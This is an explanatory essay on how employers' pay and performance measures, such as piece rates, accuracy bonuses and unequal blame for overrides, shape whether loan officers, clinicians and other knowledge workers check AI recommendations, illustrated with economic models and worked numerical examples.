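# Speed, correctness and judgement: how pay and performance measures affect whether knowledge workers check AI output

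## How knowledge work is measured, and what counts as using judgement with AI

Knowledge workers, such as loan officers, insurance claims handlers, radiologists, programmers and call-centre agents, produce mostly information or decisions. Many now have an AI system that recommends, for example, approving a loan, flagging a scan or sending a particular reply. About a third of workers in the European Union use AI tools for work, according to *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, which draws on a 2024–2025 survey of all 27 member states. The worker usually makes the final decision, and the employer relies on the worker to catch the system's mistakes. But catching them takes time, and many employers rate or pay their staff by how much they finish and how fast. How workers use the AI's answer may therefore depend on what their employer measures.

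### Why speed is easy to count and correctness is not

Office software records speed and volume as a by-product of the work. A claims system stores when a handler opened and closed each file, and a phone system stores the minutes per call. Throughput measures like these show how much work someone finishes, or how fast. They cost almost nothing to collect and are ready the same day, and a manager can read them without understanding the cases.

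Correctness is harder to measure. A bad loan looks like a good one until the borrower stops paying, perhaps two years later. Finding a missed tumour takes another radiologist, and having someone reread every scan would roughly double the labour. Some errors are never discovered. When a bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid, there is no repayment record to reveal the mistake.

The management writer Peter Drucker held that quality matters at least as much as quantity in a knowledge worker's productivity, and the benchmarking organisation APQC repeats this in its advice on measurement. However, the software employers buy often measures other things. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. The seven monitoring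 tools cover completion of tasks, work time, work speed, the content or tone of conversations, location, fatigue, and health and safety, but none records whether the work was right. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of the 15 tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include plain scheduling software and do not capture accuracy checks done by hand, so they are better evidence that firms commonly measure quantity than that they rarely check accuracy.

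### What an employer can reward

Suppose a loan officer sees an AI recommendation to approve or refuse each application. Her bank could reward any of four things.

A bank could reward a loan officer's throughput, for instance with a piece rate, which is a fixed payment for each unit of work she finishes, such as a processed application. It could also set an AI-use target, which raises her rating when she sends more queries to the AI tool, whatever the results. Accuracy pay rises with the number of answers judged correct or falls with errors. For example, a senior colleague might reread a sample of her files, and her bonus would depend on the result. Outcome-based pay depends on the later result of the work, such as whether the borrowers repay. Flat pay, the ordinary salary, depends on none of these, but she would still be under pressure to work fast if the bank promotes the fastest people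 and dismisses the slowest.

All four rewards have a weakness. The officer can process more applications by reading them less. She can also meet an AI-use target with pointless queries, which is an example of gaming, or raising a measured number without doing the work it is meant to represent. Accuracy pay requires someone who knows the right answer. An employer can get around this with a planted-error check, which means putting a known AI mistake into the queue to see whether the worker catches it. Pay based on repayment depends partly on luck, since a sound borrower can lose his job.

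Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995) is the best-known account of what goes wrong when organisations reward something other than what they want. Kerr argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, often at the expense of everything else. His examples include firms that hope for total quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". He attributes much of the problem to managers' preference for simple, quantifiable standards and to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. Economists later formalised this idea as the multitasking problem, in which rewarding only the parts of a job that an employer measures draws effort away from the rest.

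One of Kerr's cases closely resembles the situation of a worker with an AI system, although it involves no computer. An American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients who received too little complained, but those who received too much mostly kept quiet, so the measure missed most overpayments. Often the physician's statement did not make clear which of two operations had taken place. A clerk could write and ask, but the delay would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which the company also tracked. New clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" They had little financial reason to resist it, since an outstanding worker got a 5% raise, an ordinary one 4%, and a grossly negligent one 3%.

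Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then make sense. An insurer, for example, needs to pay claims promptly. It might reward speed because it can measure speed, and rely on training, supervision and professional pride for care. Kerr grants that some employees do a job well without any formal reward for it, but says the employer is then merely lucky. It is an empirical question whether pride and training are enough when an AI system makes it so much easier to be careless.

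### Following and overriding the AI's answer

Reliance means using the AI's answer, whether or not it is right. Overriding means rejecting that answer and making a different decision. Verification means checking whether an AI output is right before using it, for example by opening an applicant's bank statements or running the code. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or worse than what the person's own judgement would have produced. It can result from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny, or from a lack of time.

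Usage varies between papers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, for example, use "reliance" for following and overriding together. The underlying scheme is the same almost everywhere:

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Error: good advice wasted |
| **AI is wrong** | Error: overreliance | A mistake caught |

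An acceptance rate counts how often a person follows the AI's recommendations but not whether those recommendations were right, so a high rate alone doesn't show good or bad judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten yes-or-no decisions on which the AI is right seven times. A person follows seven of the ten recommendations. If the three she overrides are the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. If she follows all three wrong ones and overrides three good ones, only four are right. She could also get six or eight right with the same 70% acceptance rate. Choosing at random which seven recommendations to follow would give 5.8 right decisions on average, fewer than the seven she would get by accepting everything unread.

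The better the AI, the more following is simply the right thing to do. With a system that is right nine times in ten, a person who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations is certain to end up less accurate than the system alone. (This arithmetic holds for decisions with two options. When the answer is a price or a paragraph of text, rejecting a wrong one does not guarantee a right one.)

Comparing the acceptance rate with the AI's accuracy helps a little. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several possible signs of excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones. But a person can show neither sign and still accept most of the AI's mistakes. In the ten-decision example, a person who ends with six right answers has followed five of the seven good recommendations and two of the three bad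 ones. Her acceptance rate and the AI's accuracy are both 70%, and she accepts good advice slightly more often than bad.

People can also accept AI advice more often for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that used photographs and specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow the advice more often, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right in this experiment. Seeing the assessments did not help participants catch the system's errors.

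The opposite error, failing to use good advice, is also common. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* summarises many experiments in which people gave their own estimate too much weight against an adviser's, which psychologists call advice discounting. An employer who rewarded staff simply for overriding AI advice, as proof that they were thinking, would encourage this error.

Using judgement with AI means deciding whether to follow or override it based on something the person knows or has found out about the case, which is not the same as disagreeing with it. Records usually don't show that basis. A loan officer who read the bank statements and agreed with the AI leaves the same log entry as a colleague who clicked "accept" without looking. Researchers can get closer by observing whether people open the evidence. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models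 with Varied Explanations* (2026) who expressed less trust in the AI made more use of the underlying evidence, though the association was small. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Checking AI output is also different from being able to spot its errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well that person can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and treats the losses from each separately. This distinction matters for pay because a bonus might persuade a worker to check more often, but it will not by itself give her the knowledge to recognise an error.

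### Two ways to measure reliance

For decisions with a right answer, the usual measure is the share of the AI's wrong advice that people follow. If the AI is wrong on 20 cases and a worker follows it on 8 of them, the share is 40%. The measure excludes correct advice, so following good recommendations doesn't count against her. It can still make her look worse than she should, because she might have made some of those 8 mistakes without AI.

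Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice, and count only the cases in which a person gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this method with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts gave up a correct first assessment after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. This figure leaves out every case in which an expert's first estimate was already wrong, so it does not show that pathologists are nearly immune to bad advice.

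Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Most offices don't require this. The procedure makes participants do thinking that a worker in a hurry would skip, so these experiments may understate how often workers skip it under a volume target.

For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person's estimate moves toward the AI's:

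weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a claims handler estimates a repair at $10,000, the AI estimates $14,000, and the handler settles on $11,000. She has moved $1,000 of a possible $4,000, so the weight she gave the AI's advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the two initial estimates are the same, because the formula then divides by zero.

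Typical values are well below 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* puts the rational weight at about 0.5 when the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate. A more accurate adviser deserves more weight, so a high weight, like a high acceptance rate, is not in itself a fault.

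Averages can also mislead by hiding whether a person weighs the advice in every case. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3 might come from a person who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from one who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%.

### What each kind of evidence can show

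Researchers use theoretical models to predict what a worker would do, given assumptions about what she wants and how much time and effort checking takes. Such a model can show that skipping the check is rational under a given pay scheme, even if the worker is neither lazy nor biased. It doesn't establish how many real workers behave that way or how much it matters.

Field data come from actual jobs, with workers' wages at stake. When a company or researcher randomly varies pay between workers, the data can isolate the effect of pay. Ordinary company records are weaker evidence, because firms tend to change software, targets and staffing at the same time. These records also tend to show how much work was done and how often workers accepted AI output, but not whether the output was correct, so they supply only the columns of the two-by-two table.

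In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answers, can insert mistakes, and can assign time limits or bonuses at random, but it is hard to apply the results to a workplace. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 only simulated the AI. Researchers also often give little thought to pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with online crowd workers. Of the 88 papers that described the payment, 41 mentioned only a base payment and no bonus, and most gave no reason for the amount. A fixed fee for finishing a study works much like a piece rate for someone who does many studies a day, because she earns more per hour the sooner she finishes. Some of the overreliance on AI in this literature may be a response to that incentive to work quickly.

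Case reports, such as court rulings, inquiries and press investigations, can show that something happened and how, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or what caused it. Kerr reports that in Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding them competent, and that 570 of 598 proceedings in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. These figures don't establish that the higher fee led to more findings of incapacity, because Kerr gives none for a county that paid the same fee either way, and perhaps most people who reached such a hearing really were incapacitated.

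Surveys can record what logs do not, such as how hurried people feel and why they say they skipped a check. American workers who report more intensive electronic monitoring also report more pressure to work faster than they feel is healthy or safe, according to Equitable Growth (2024). The same respondents reported both, so the link does not establish that the monitoring caused the pressure. People's accounts of their own AI use are a rough guide at best. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' stated reliance on the system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

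## Why pay for speed can make accepting AI output rational

How far a loan officer on a piece rate will cut her reading depends on how much the bank pays per application, how tiring careful reading is and how much she minds being wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, combined these factors in what became the standard economic model of the multitasking problem. Their examples are teachers, builders and salespeople, and none involve AI. More recent models include an AI system and deal with the narrower choice of whether to accept a particular answer.

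### Rewarding volume when accuracy goes unmeasured

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model a worker divides her effort between tasks, here volume and accuracy. Effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, because both use the same hours and attention. The employer cannot see effort, only measures of its results, which may be noisy. It pays in proportion to those measures:

pay = base salary + a₁ × measured volume + a₂ × measured accuracy

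The worker increases each kind of effort until the strain of doing a little more would offset the extra pay. If the employer doesn't measure accuracy, a₂ is zero, and the worker is only as careful as she wants to be for her own reasons. If the employer then raises a₁, the worker puts more effort into volume. She takes less care because being careful is now more of a strain and still earns her nothing.

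An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. The officer puts effort v into volume and effort c into accuracy, at a total cost to her of ½v² + ½c² + ½vc − 6c. The term ½vc means that more of one effort makes the other more costly, and −6c is the satisfaction she gets from careful work. Each unit of either effort is worth $12 to the bank. She chooses v and c so that v + ½c equals the piece rate and c + ½v equals 6, unless that would make one of them negative. The last column gives the value of her work to the bank minus its cost to her.

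| Piece rate per unit of volume | Effort on volume | Effort on accuracy | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 6 | $90 |
| $6 | 4 | 4 | $96 |
| $9 | 8 | 2 | $90 |
| $12 | 12 | 0 | $72 |

(Zero here means no more than the minimum the job requires.) When the rate rises from $6 to $9, the officer's total effort increases and her effort on volume doubles, but she takes half as much care. A manager who looked only at volume would think the change had worked. A rate of $12 equals what volume is worth to the bank and would be right if volume were the whole job, but here it does worse than paying no piece rate.

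The general formula for the best volume reward, when nobody measures accuracy and the worker does some of each, is

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on volume and on accuracy. C₁₂ is how much more tiring extra effort on one becomes as effort on the other rises, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the volume measure. Office software counts cases almost perfectly, so σ² is close to zero and the denominator is close to 1. In the example, that makes the best piece rate 12 − 12 × ½ = $6. The best piece rate is lower when accuracy matters more and when it competes more with volume for the worker's attention.

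Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs in which effort is time that the worker can move freely between tasks. Any reward for volume, however small, then leads her to spend all her time on volume, because an hour spent on accuracy is just as tiring and earns nothing. If the work is worthless without some accuracy, the best contract is a fixed wage. Their example is home remodelling, where few contracts include a bonus for finishing on time, though one would be easy to write. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that the builder would neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner can't measure. The result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. But it requires a worker who will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, rather than nothing, and divide it as the employer wishes.

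An employer can therefore encourage accuracy by paying for it, even on a poor measure, or by paying less for volume. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) adds that when accuracy and volume compete closely, the rewards for them have to match, so a poor measure of accuracy weakens both rewards. He treats gaming as a variant of the same problem. At the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' performance daily, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in an estimated $2.6 million and cost the bank $185 million in penalties.

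An AI system probably makes the trade-off between accuracy and volume worse. An officer in a hurry would otherwise have to read some of the case to reach a decision, but now she can accept the system's recommendation and finish the case without reading any of it.

### When the less accurate answer pays better

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled that choice in order to train AI systems that work well with people. In their model, a person sees a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it, then either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the problem alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a slightly more general version of the model to explain overreliance.

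A correct final answer earns the worker a reward γ, and a wrong one costs her a penalty β. Deciding for herself costs λ in time and effort, whatever the result. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and she is right with probability P_H when she decides alone. On average she gets

from accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

from deciding alone: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

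P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

A right answer earns her the reward and avoids the penalty, so being right rather than wrong is worth γ + β to her. If deciding alone cost her nothing, she would use whichever answer was more likely to be right. Any positive cost lowers the accuracy she should require of the AI, and lowers it further when γ + β is smaller.

Suppose the bank pays the loan officer $0.50 a case. Accepting the AI's recommendation takes one minute, and deciding for herself takes four minutes more. In those four minutes she could have accepted the AI's recommendation on four other cases, so λ is $2. She is right 95% of the time and the AI 85%. If γ + β is $10, the threshold is 0.95 − 2/10 = 0.75. The AI's accuracy is above this, so she earns more by accepting its answer, even though she knows it is more likely to be wrong than her own. Her extra ten percentage points of accuracy are worth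 only $1 to her, less than the $2 in pay she would lose by deciding for herself. She earns more by deciding for herself only if γ + β is more than $20. At $40, for example, the threshold is 0.95 − 2/40 = 0.90, which is above the AI's accuracy.

In an hour, she can accept the AI's output on 60 cases, earning $30 in piece rates and making about nine mistakes, or decide 12 cases herself, earning $6 and making fewer than one mistake.

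The AI's confidence usually varies from case to case, and the worker applies the same threshold to each one. With γ + β at $10, she decides alone only where the AI is less than 75% sure. Where it is between 75% and 95% sure, she would be more accurate than the AI but accepts its answer anyway. This is overreliance without automation bias, and Holstein and colleagues stress that a rational worker with perfect information would still do it. They expect the problem to be worst in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where caseloads are heavy and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement.

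They also infer that the remedy lies in incentives and not in training people or improving the AI's explanations, and they propose a bonus for correct independent decisions. They are right about training but wrong about explanations. Training could not change the officer's choice in the $10 example, because even if she were never wrong, her advantage over the AI would be worth only $1.50. But an explanation that let her reach the same accuracy in less than two extra minutes would bring λ below $1, and she would decide for herself. Cutting the piece rate would also lower λ.

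Accepting the worse answer is not always bad for the employer either. If a wrong decision costs the bank $15, ten points of accuracy are worth $1.50 a case, and the bank should give that up to save four minutes of her time. At $2,000 per wrong decision, the same ten points are worth $200 a case. The harm comes from the gap between what an error costs the bank and what it costs her.

Raising accuracy pay doesn't close this gap if it applies to every case she finishes, because the cases she gives up by checking would have earned accuracy pay too. With γ = β = $5, a case she accepts unread earns an average of 0.85 × $5 − 0.15 × $5 = $3.50 in accuracy pay, plus the $0.50 piece rate. Four such cases are worth $16, so λ is $16 rather than $2, and the threshold falls below zero. Raising γ and β to $20 each doesn't help, because the accuracy pay on the forgone cases rises as well. The earlier result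 for $40 holds only if those cases would have earned no accuracy pay. If the bank instead uses a pure fine, with no reward and $10 deducted for each error, a case accepted unread earns her $0.50 but costs her $1.50 in expected fines, so rushing through more of them loses money.

### When mistakes cost more after an override

So far every mistake has carried the same penalty for the worker. In practice, a manager may blame an officer for a mistake made by overriding the system but forgive one made by following it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this asymmetry, using the example of a judge who can release or jail a defendant. If jailing someone harmless is 1 unit bad and releasing someone dangerous is 3 units bad, the judge should release anyone whose chance of being dangerous is at most 1 in 4. If a release that goes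 wrong is 4 units worse for the judge when the algorithm had recommended jail, the limit in those cases falls to 1 in 8. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after talking to the defendant then follows the algorithm's recommendation to jail, and what the judge learned in the courtroom goes unused. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers withhold the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, so that the judge has nothing to deviate from.

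The acceptance rule can take in unequal blame if it has two penalties, β_F for a mistake made by following the AI and β_O for a mistake made by overriding it. Accepting is then at least as good when

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β_F ≥ P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β_O − λ

Suppose λ is zero, so that deciding for herself takes the officer no extra time. The AI is still right 85% of the time and the officer 95%. She gains 5 for a right answer, loses 5 for accepting a wrong answer from the AI, and loses 30 for a mistake of her own. Accepting the AI's answer yields an average of 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 5 = 3.5, while deciding for herself yields 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 30 = 3.25. She therefore accepts the less accurate answer, even though checking takes no extra time. If both penalties were 5, deciding for herself would yield 4.5.

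Accepting the AI's output becomes the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong override reaches 25, five times the penalty for wrongly accepting. The threshold is this high because the worker is much more accurate than the AI. If she were right 90% of the time instead of 95%, a penalty of 10 would be enough. Time pressure also lowers the threshold. At 95% accuracy, a time cost of just 0.5 reduces it from 25 to 15.

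The calculation simplifies by deducting 30 for every mistake she makes when deciding alone, even when the AI would have given the same wrong answer and nobody could accuse her of overriding it. For decisions with two options, if her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, correcting for this raises the value of deciding alone to about 3.44, still just below 3.5. If she and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, the correction could easily raise it above 3.5.

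How unequal the blame is varies by profession, and the evidence is thin. In medicine, *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability rules, concludes that following the machine's recommendation appears legally safer for the practitioner. But all ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) raised the concern that relying on an AI without thinking critically could itself amount to negligence. One worried that having to document whether they had accepted or rejected its advice could affect their liability. If a court or an employer punishes blind acceptance more harshly than an honest mistake, the same formula favours overriding.

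Stricter liability can also either reduce or increase the use of AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a physician who is reimbursed for using an AI tool on a group of patients for whom it may be less accurate. With low liability, the physician uses it too much because the reimbursement outweighs the legal risk. With moderate liability, the physician uses it too little. With high liability, the developer makes the tool as accurate for this group as for other patients, which removes much of the legal risk, and the reimbursement again leads to overuse.

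### What the rule assumes about the worker

The acceptance rule requires the worker to know how often she and the AI are right, and few workers have those figures. If the AI is right 70% of the time but the officer believes it is right 80% of the time, then with a threshold of 0.75 she accepts its output when by her own standard she shouldn't. Overrating her own accuracy, as people do in the experiments on advice discounting, makes her less likely to accept. Wrong beliefs could therefore either add to the effect of speed pay or hide it.

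It is even less realistic to assume that she either accepts an answer unread or redoes the whole case. Most checking lies in between, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, with more effort catching more of the AI's errors. Suppose a one-minute look at the applicant's bank statements catches half of the AI's mistakes, and she can correct them on the spot. Accuracy rises from 85% to 92.5%, which is worth $0.75 to her when γ + β is $10. The minute costs her $0.50, so she takes the quick look even though a full review isn't worth her time. If the look caught only a quarter of the mistakes, she would skip it. Pay for speed therefore need not lead her to accept answers unread, but it eliminates the slow checks first, and those may be the only ones that find subtle errors.

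Professional pride, in the sense of caring about being right for its own sake, adds to γ + β. In the example, the officer would need to value a correct decision at $10 more than the $10 already at stake before she gave up $2 to make it herself. Many professionals may well care that much about a cancer diagnosis, and fewer about the two-hundredth routine expense claim of the day. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this kind of motivation. Flat pay works in it because people do some unmeasured work willingly, as when teachers teach children to think without a bonus for it. Under a piece rate people may still be willing to do such work, but they lose pay by spending time on it.

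### Choosing how carefully to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, relax several of these assumptions at once. A worker in their model chooses how much of the work to hand to the AI and how much effort to spend on verification. More effort catches more errors, but each further bit of effort catches fewer than the last. When she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. If p_a and p_w are the chances that the AI and the worker succeed, and φ is the share of AI errors she detects, a task she hands over ends well with probability

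p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

The institution she works for usually has more at stake in the result than she does and bears only part of the burden of her effort, so handing a task to the AI can benefit her and harm the institution. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative numbers, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to the institution, and her effort reduces the institution's payoff by 30% as much as it reduces hers. Suppose the effort of doing the task herself reduces her payoff by 2, and therefore the institution's by 0.6. If she hands the task over and doesn't check, the chance of success falls by 10 percentage points. She saves 2 and loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, a net gain of 0.6. The institution saves 0.6 and loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6, a net loss of 2. For a worker who does no checking, the condition for handing over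 the task is the same as Holstein and colleagues' acceptance rule.

Whether a worker checks AI output depends mainly on how good she is at finding errors. Workers in the model do the task by hand, delegate it and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. Small differences in skill can move a worker abruptly from one of these to another because, in the basic model, if she gains from delegating some of her work, she gains more from delegating all of it. The shift becomes gradual when Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the amount delegated. AI raises the quality of work by people who verify well and can lower it for those who verify badly. Getting slightly better at verification may even make a worker's output worse, if it leads her to stop working by hand before she can catch enough of the AI's errors.

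In the model, a limit on the worker's time comes closest to a volume target. Under this limit, some people who would have done the task by hand no longer can. Those who are poor at verification then delegate to the AI without checking, so quality falls for a wider range of workers. More workers also delegate when they overestimate the AI's accuracy, for example by believing it is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, and this harms the institution. If they instead believe the figure is 60%, more of them work by hand, which avoids some of the harm but also loses some of the benefits.

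Huang and colleagues also test remedies. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success improves quality for some workers but reduces the institution's return from others, partly because the institution has to pay for that share. Directly rewarding verification leads more workers to verify, but the institution can do this only if it can observe verification, which ordinary records rarely allow.

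Huang and colleagues fit the model to one real clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings, counting a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts'. Over 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. The result is consistent with the trade of accuracy for speed that the theory predicts, but the drop in accuracy was only two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model.

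## Why paying for accuracy gets harder as AI improves

An employer who wants loan officers to check an AI system's recommendations can pay them for correct answers. If the AI is wrong on one application in ten, an officer who checks carefully gets clearly better results than a colleague who accepts everything, and so earns more. If the AI is wrong on only one in a hundred, the two officers' results and pay are almost the same. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. The more reliable the AI becomes, the more an employer has to pay people to keep checking it, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research.

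### How rare errors weaken accuracy pay

Yin, Su and Li, in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use a simple model to show how this happens. The AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she catches and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The chance that her final answer is right is

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose the employer pays her R for each correct answer. A little more effort makes her more likely to catch an error, but this only matters when there is an error to catch. She therefore increases her effort until

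R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

where q′(e) and c′(e) are how much a little more effort adds to her chance of catching an error and to her cost. Halving the AI's error rate has the same effect on her effort as halving her reward.

In the simplest version, q(e) = e and effort costs the officer e²/2 dollars, so she chooses e = R × p. To get her to choose an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the AI's errors, the employer must pay $5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Most of this money rewards her for the AI's accuracy. At an error rate of 1%, she would earn an average of $49.50 per application by accepting everything unread and $49.75 by choosing an effort of 0.5. The employer pays nearly $50 per application to give her an extra 25 cents for checking, which is enough because the effort costs her only 12.5 cents.

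If the employer instead keeps the reward at $5, the officer checks less as the AI improves:

| AI's error rate | Effort at $5 per correct answer | Wrong answers that get through | Reward needed for an effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0% | $2.50 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 3.75% | $3.33 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | $5 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% | $10 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | $50 |

Cutting the AI's error rate from 20% to 10% makes the final results worse, because the officer's checking effort falls faster than the AI improves. Below 10%, the results get better again, even though she checks less and less.

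Professional pride can weaken in the same way. An officer with no bonus who cares about getting the right result would have to value each correct answer at $50 to make an effort of 0.5 with the 1% AI. The Wharton summary concludes that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That may be too pessimistic about people who consider checking a duty, because their satisfaction comes from having checked, whether or not there was an error.

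### Can a cleverer payment rule help?

Yin and colleagues' first theorem covers pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, for a worker who doesn't mind risk. To sustain any given effort, average pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on the effort the employer wants. As above, effort improves accuracy only in proportion to p, so pay has to rise with accuracy at a rate of at least C/p. Since pay can't be negative even for someone who gets everything wrong, someone who is nearly always right must be paid a very large amount. Random spot checks don't reduce this cost. If the employer verifies one answer in 20, the reward for each verified correct answer must be 20 times higher, which is $1,000 in the example with the 1% AI.

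Their second theorem covers every rule based only on which answers turned out to be correct, provided more correct answers never lower pay. This includes bonuses for passing a threshold and rewards for agreeing with other workers. Average pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is much slower, at least C × log(1/p) for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The logarithm comes from the curve of average pay against the share of correct answers, x. At a given effort, the share of wrong answers, 1 − x, is proportional to p, so the curve's slope must be at least C/(1 − x). This minimum slope grows without limit as x approaches 1, and adding up the slopes along the curve gives the logarithm. For an effort of 0.5 in the example, each tenfold fall in the error rate raises the minimum average pay by about $0.58 per answer.

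However, the proof assumes that a single payment rule has to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can design a cheaper rule. Suppose the AI's error rate is 1% and the bank pays about $82 for each batch of 100 answers if they are all right, and nothing otherwise. The officer again chooses an effort of 0.5 and earns the bonus about 61% of the time, so it costs the bank about $0.50 an answer instead of $50. If the AI's error rate then falls to 0.1%, her effort under this rule drops below 0.08, and the bank needs batches of about 1,000 answers to bring it back to 0.5.

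With a long batch, the bank has to find out whether every answer was right, and the officer loses the whole $82 over one subtle error. Once she knows she has made a mistake, she has no reason to check the rest of the batch. Paying for accuracy can therefore stay affordable for longer than the two theorems suggest, but only where it is easy to tell whether answers are correct and workers will accept pay that depends a good deal on luck.

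### Fines and limited liability

Accuracy pay is so expensive in these examples because pay cannot fall below zero, a condition called limited liability. Without it, the bank could fine the officer $50 for each wrong answer instead of paying her $50 for each right one. The difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer would still be $50, so she would still choose an effort of 0.5.

With the 1% AI, she would make a mistake on one application in 200, and her fines would average $0.25 per application. The bank would have to pay her $0.375 per application to cover the fines and her effort, but it would get $0.25 back in fines. Its net cost would be $0.125 per application, the same as the cost of her effort.

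The fine would be hard to collect. A single mistake would cancel her pay for 133 applications. Over a month of 1,000 applications, she would earn $375 and pay an average of $250 in fines, but in about one month in eight she would end up owing the bank money. Few people would accept a job like that, and some couldn't pay the fines. Dismissal also works as a fine, but only up to what the worker would lose by leaving.

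Accuracy pay costs less than it seems if it can replace salary the bank would have paid anyway. If the bank has to offer about $5 per application to hire anyone, it can make nearly all of that conditional on being right. At an error rate of 10%, this sustains an effort of 0.5 for almost no extra money, but at 1% the same $5 sustains only 0.05.

### Choosing a less reliable AI

According to Bastani and Cachon, an employer facing this problem may reasonably delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans had already found in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an employer who wants human effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability. In the table above, a bank paying $5 per correct answer ends up with the fewest final mistakes when it uses the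 AI that is wrong 20% of the time, but its officers have to work much harder.

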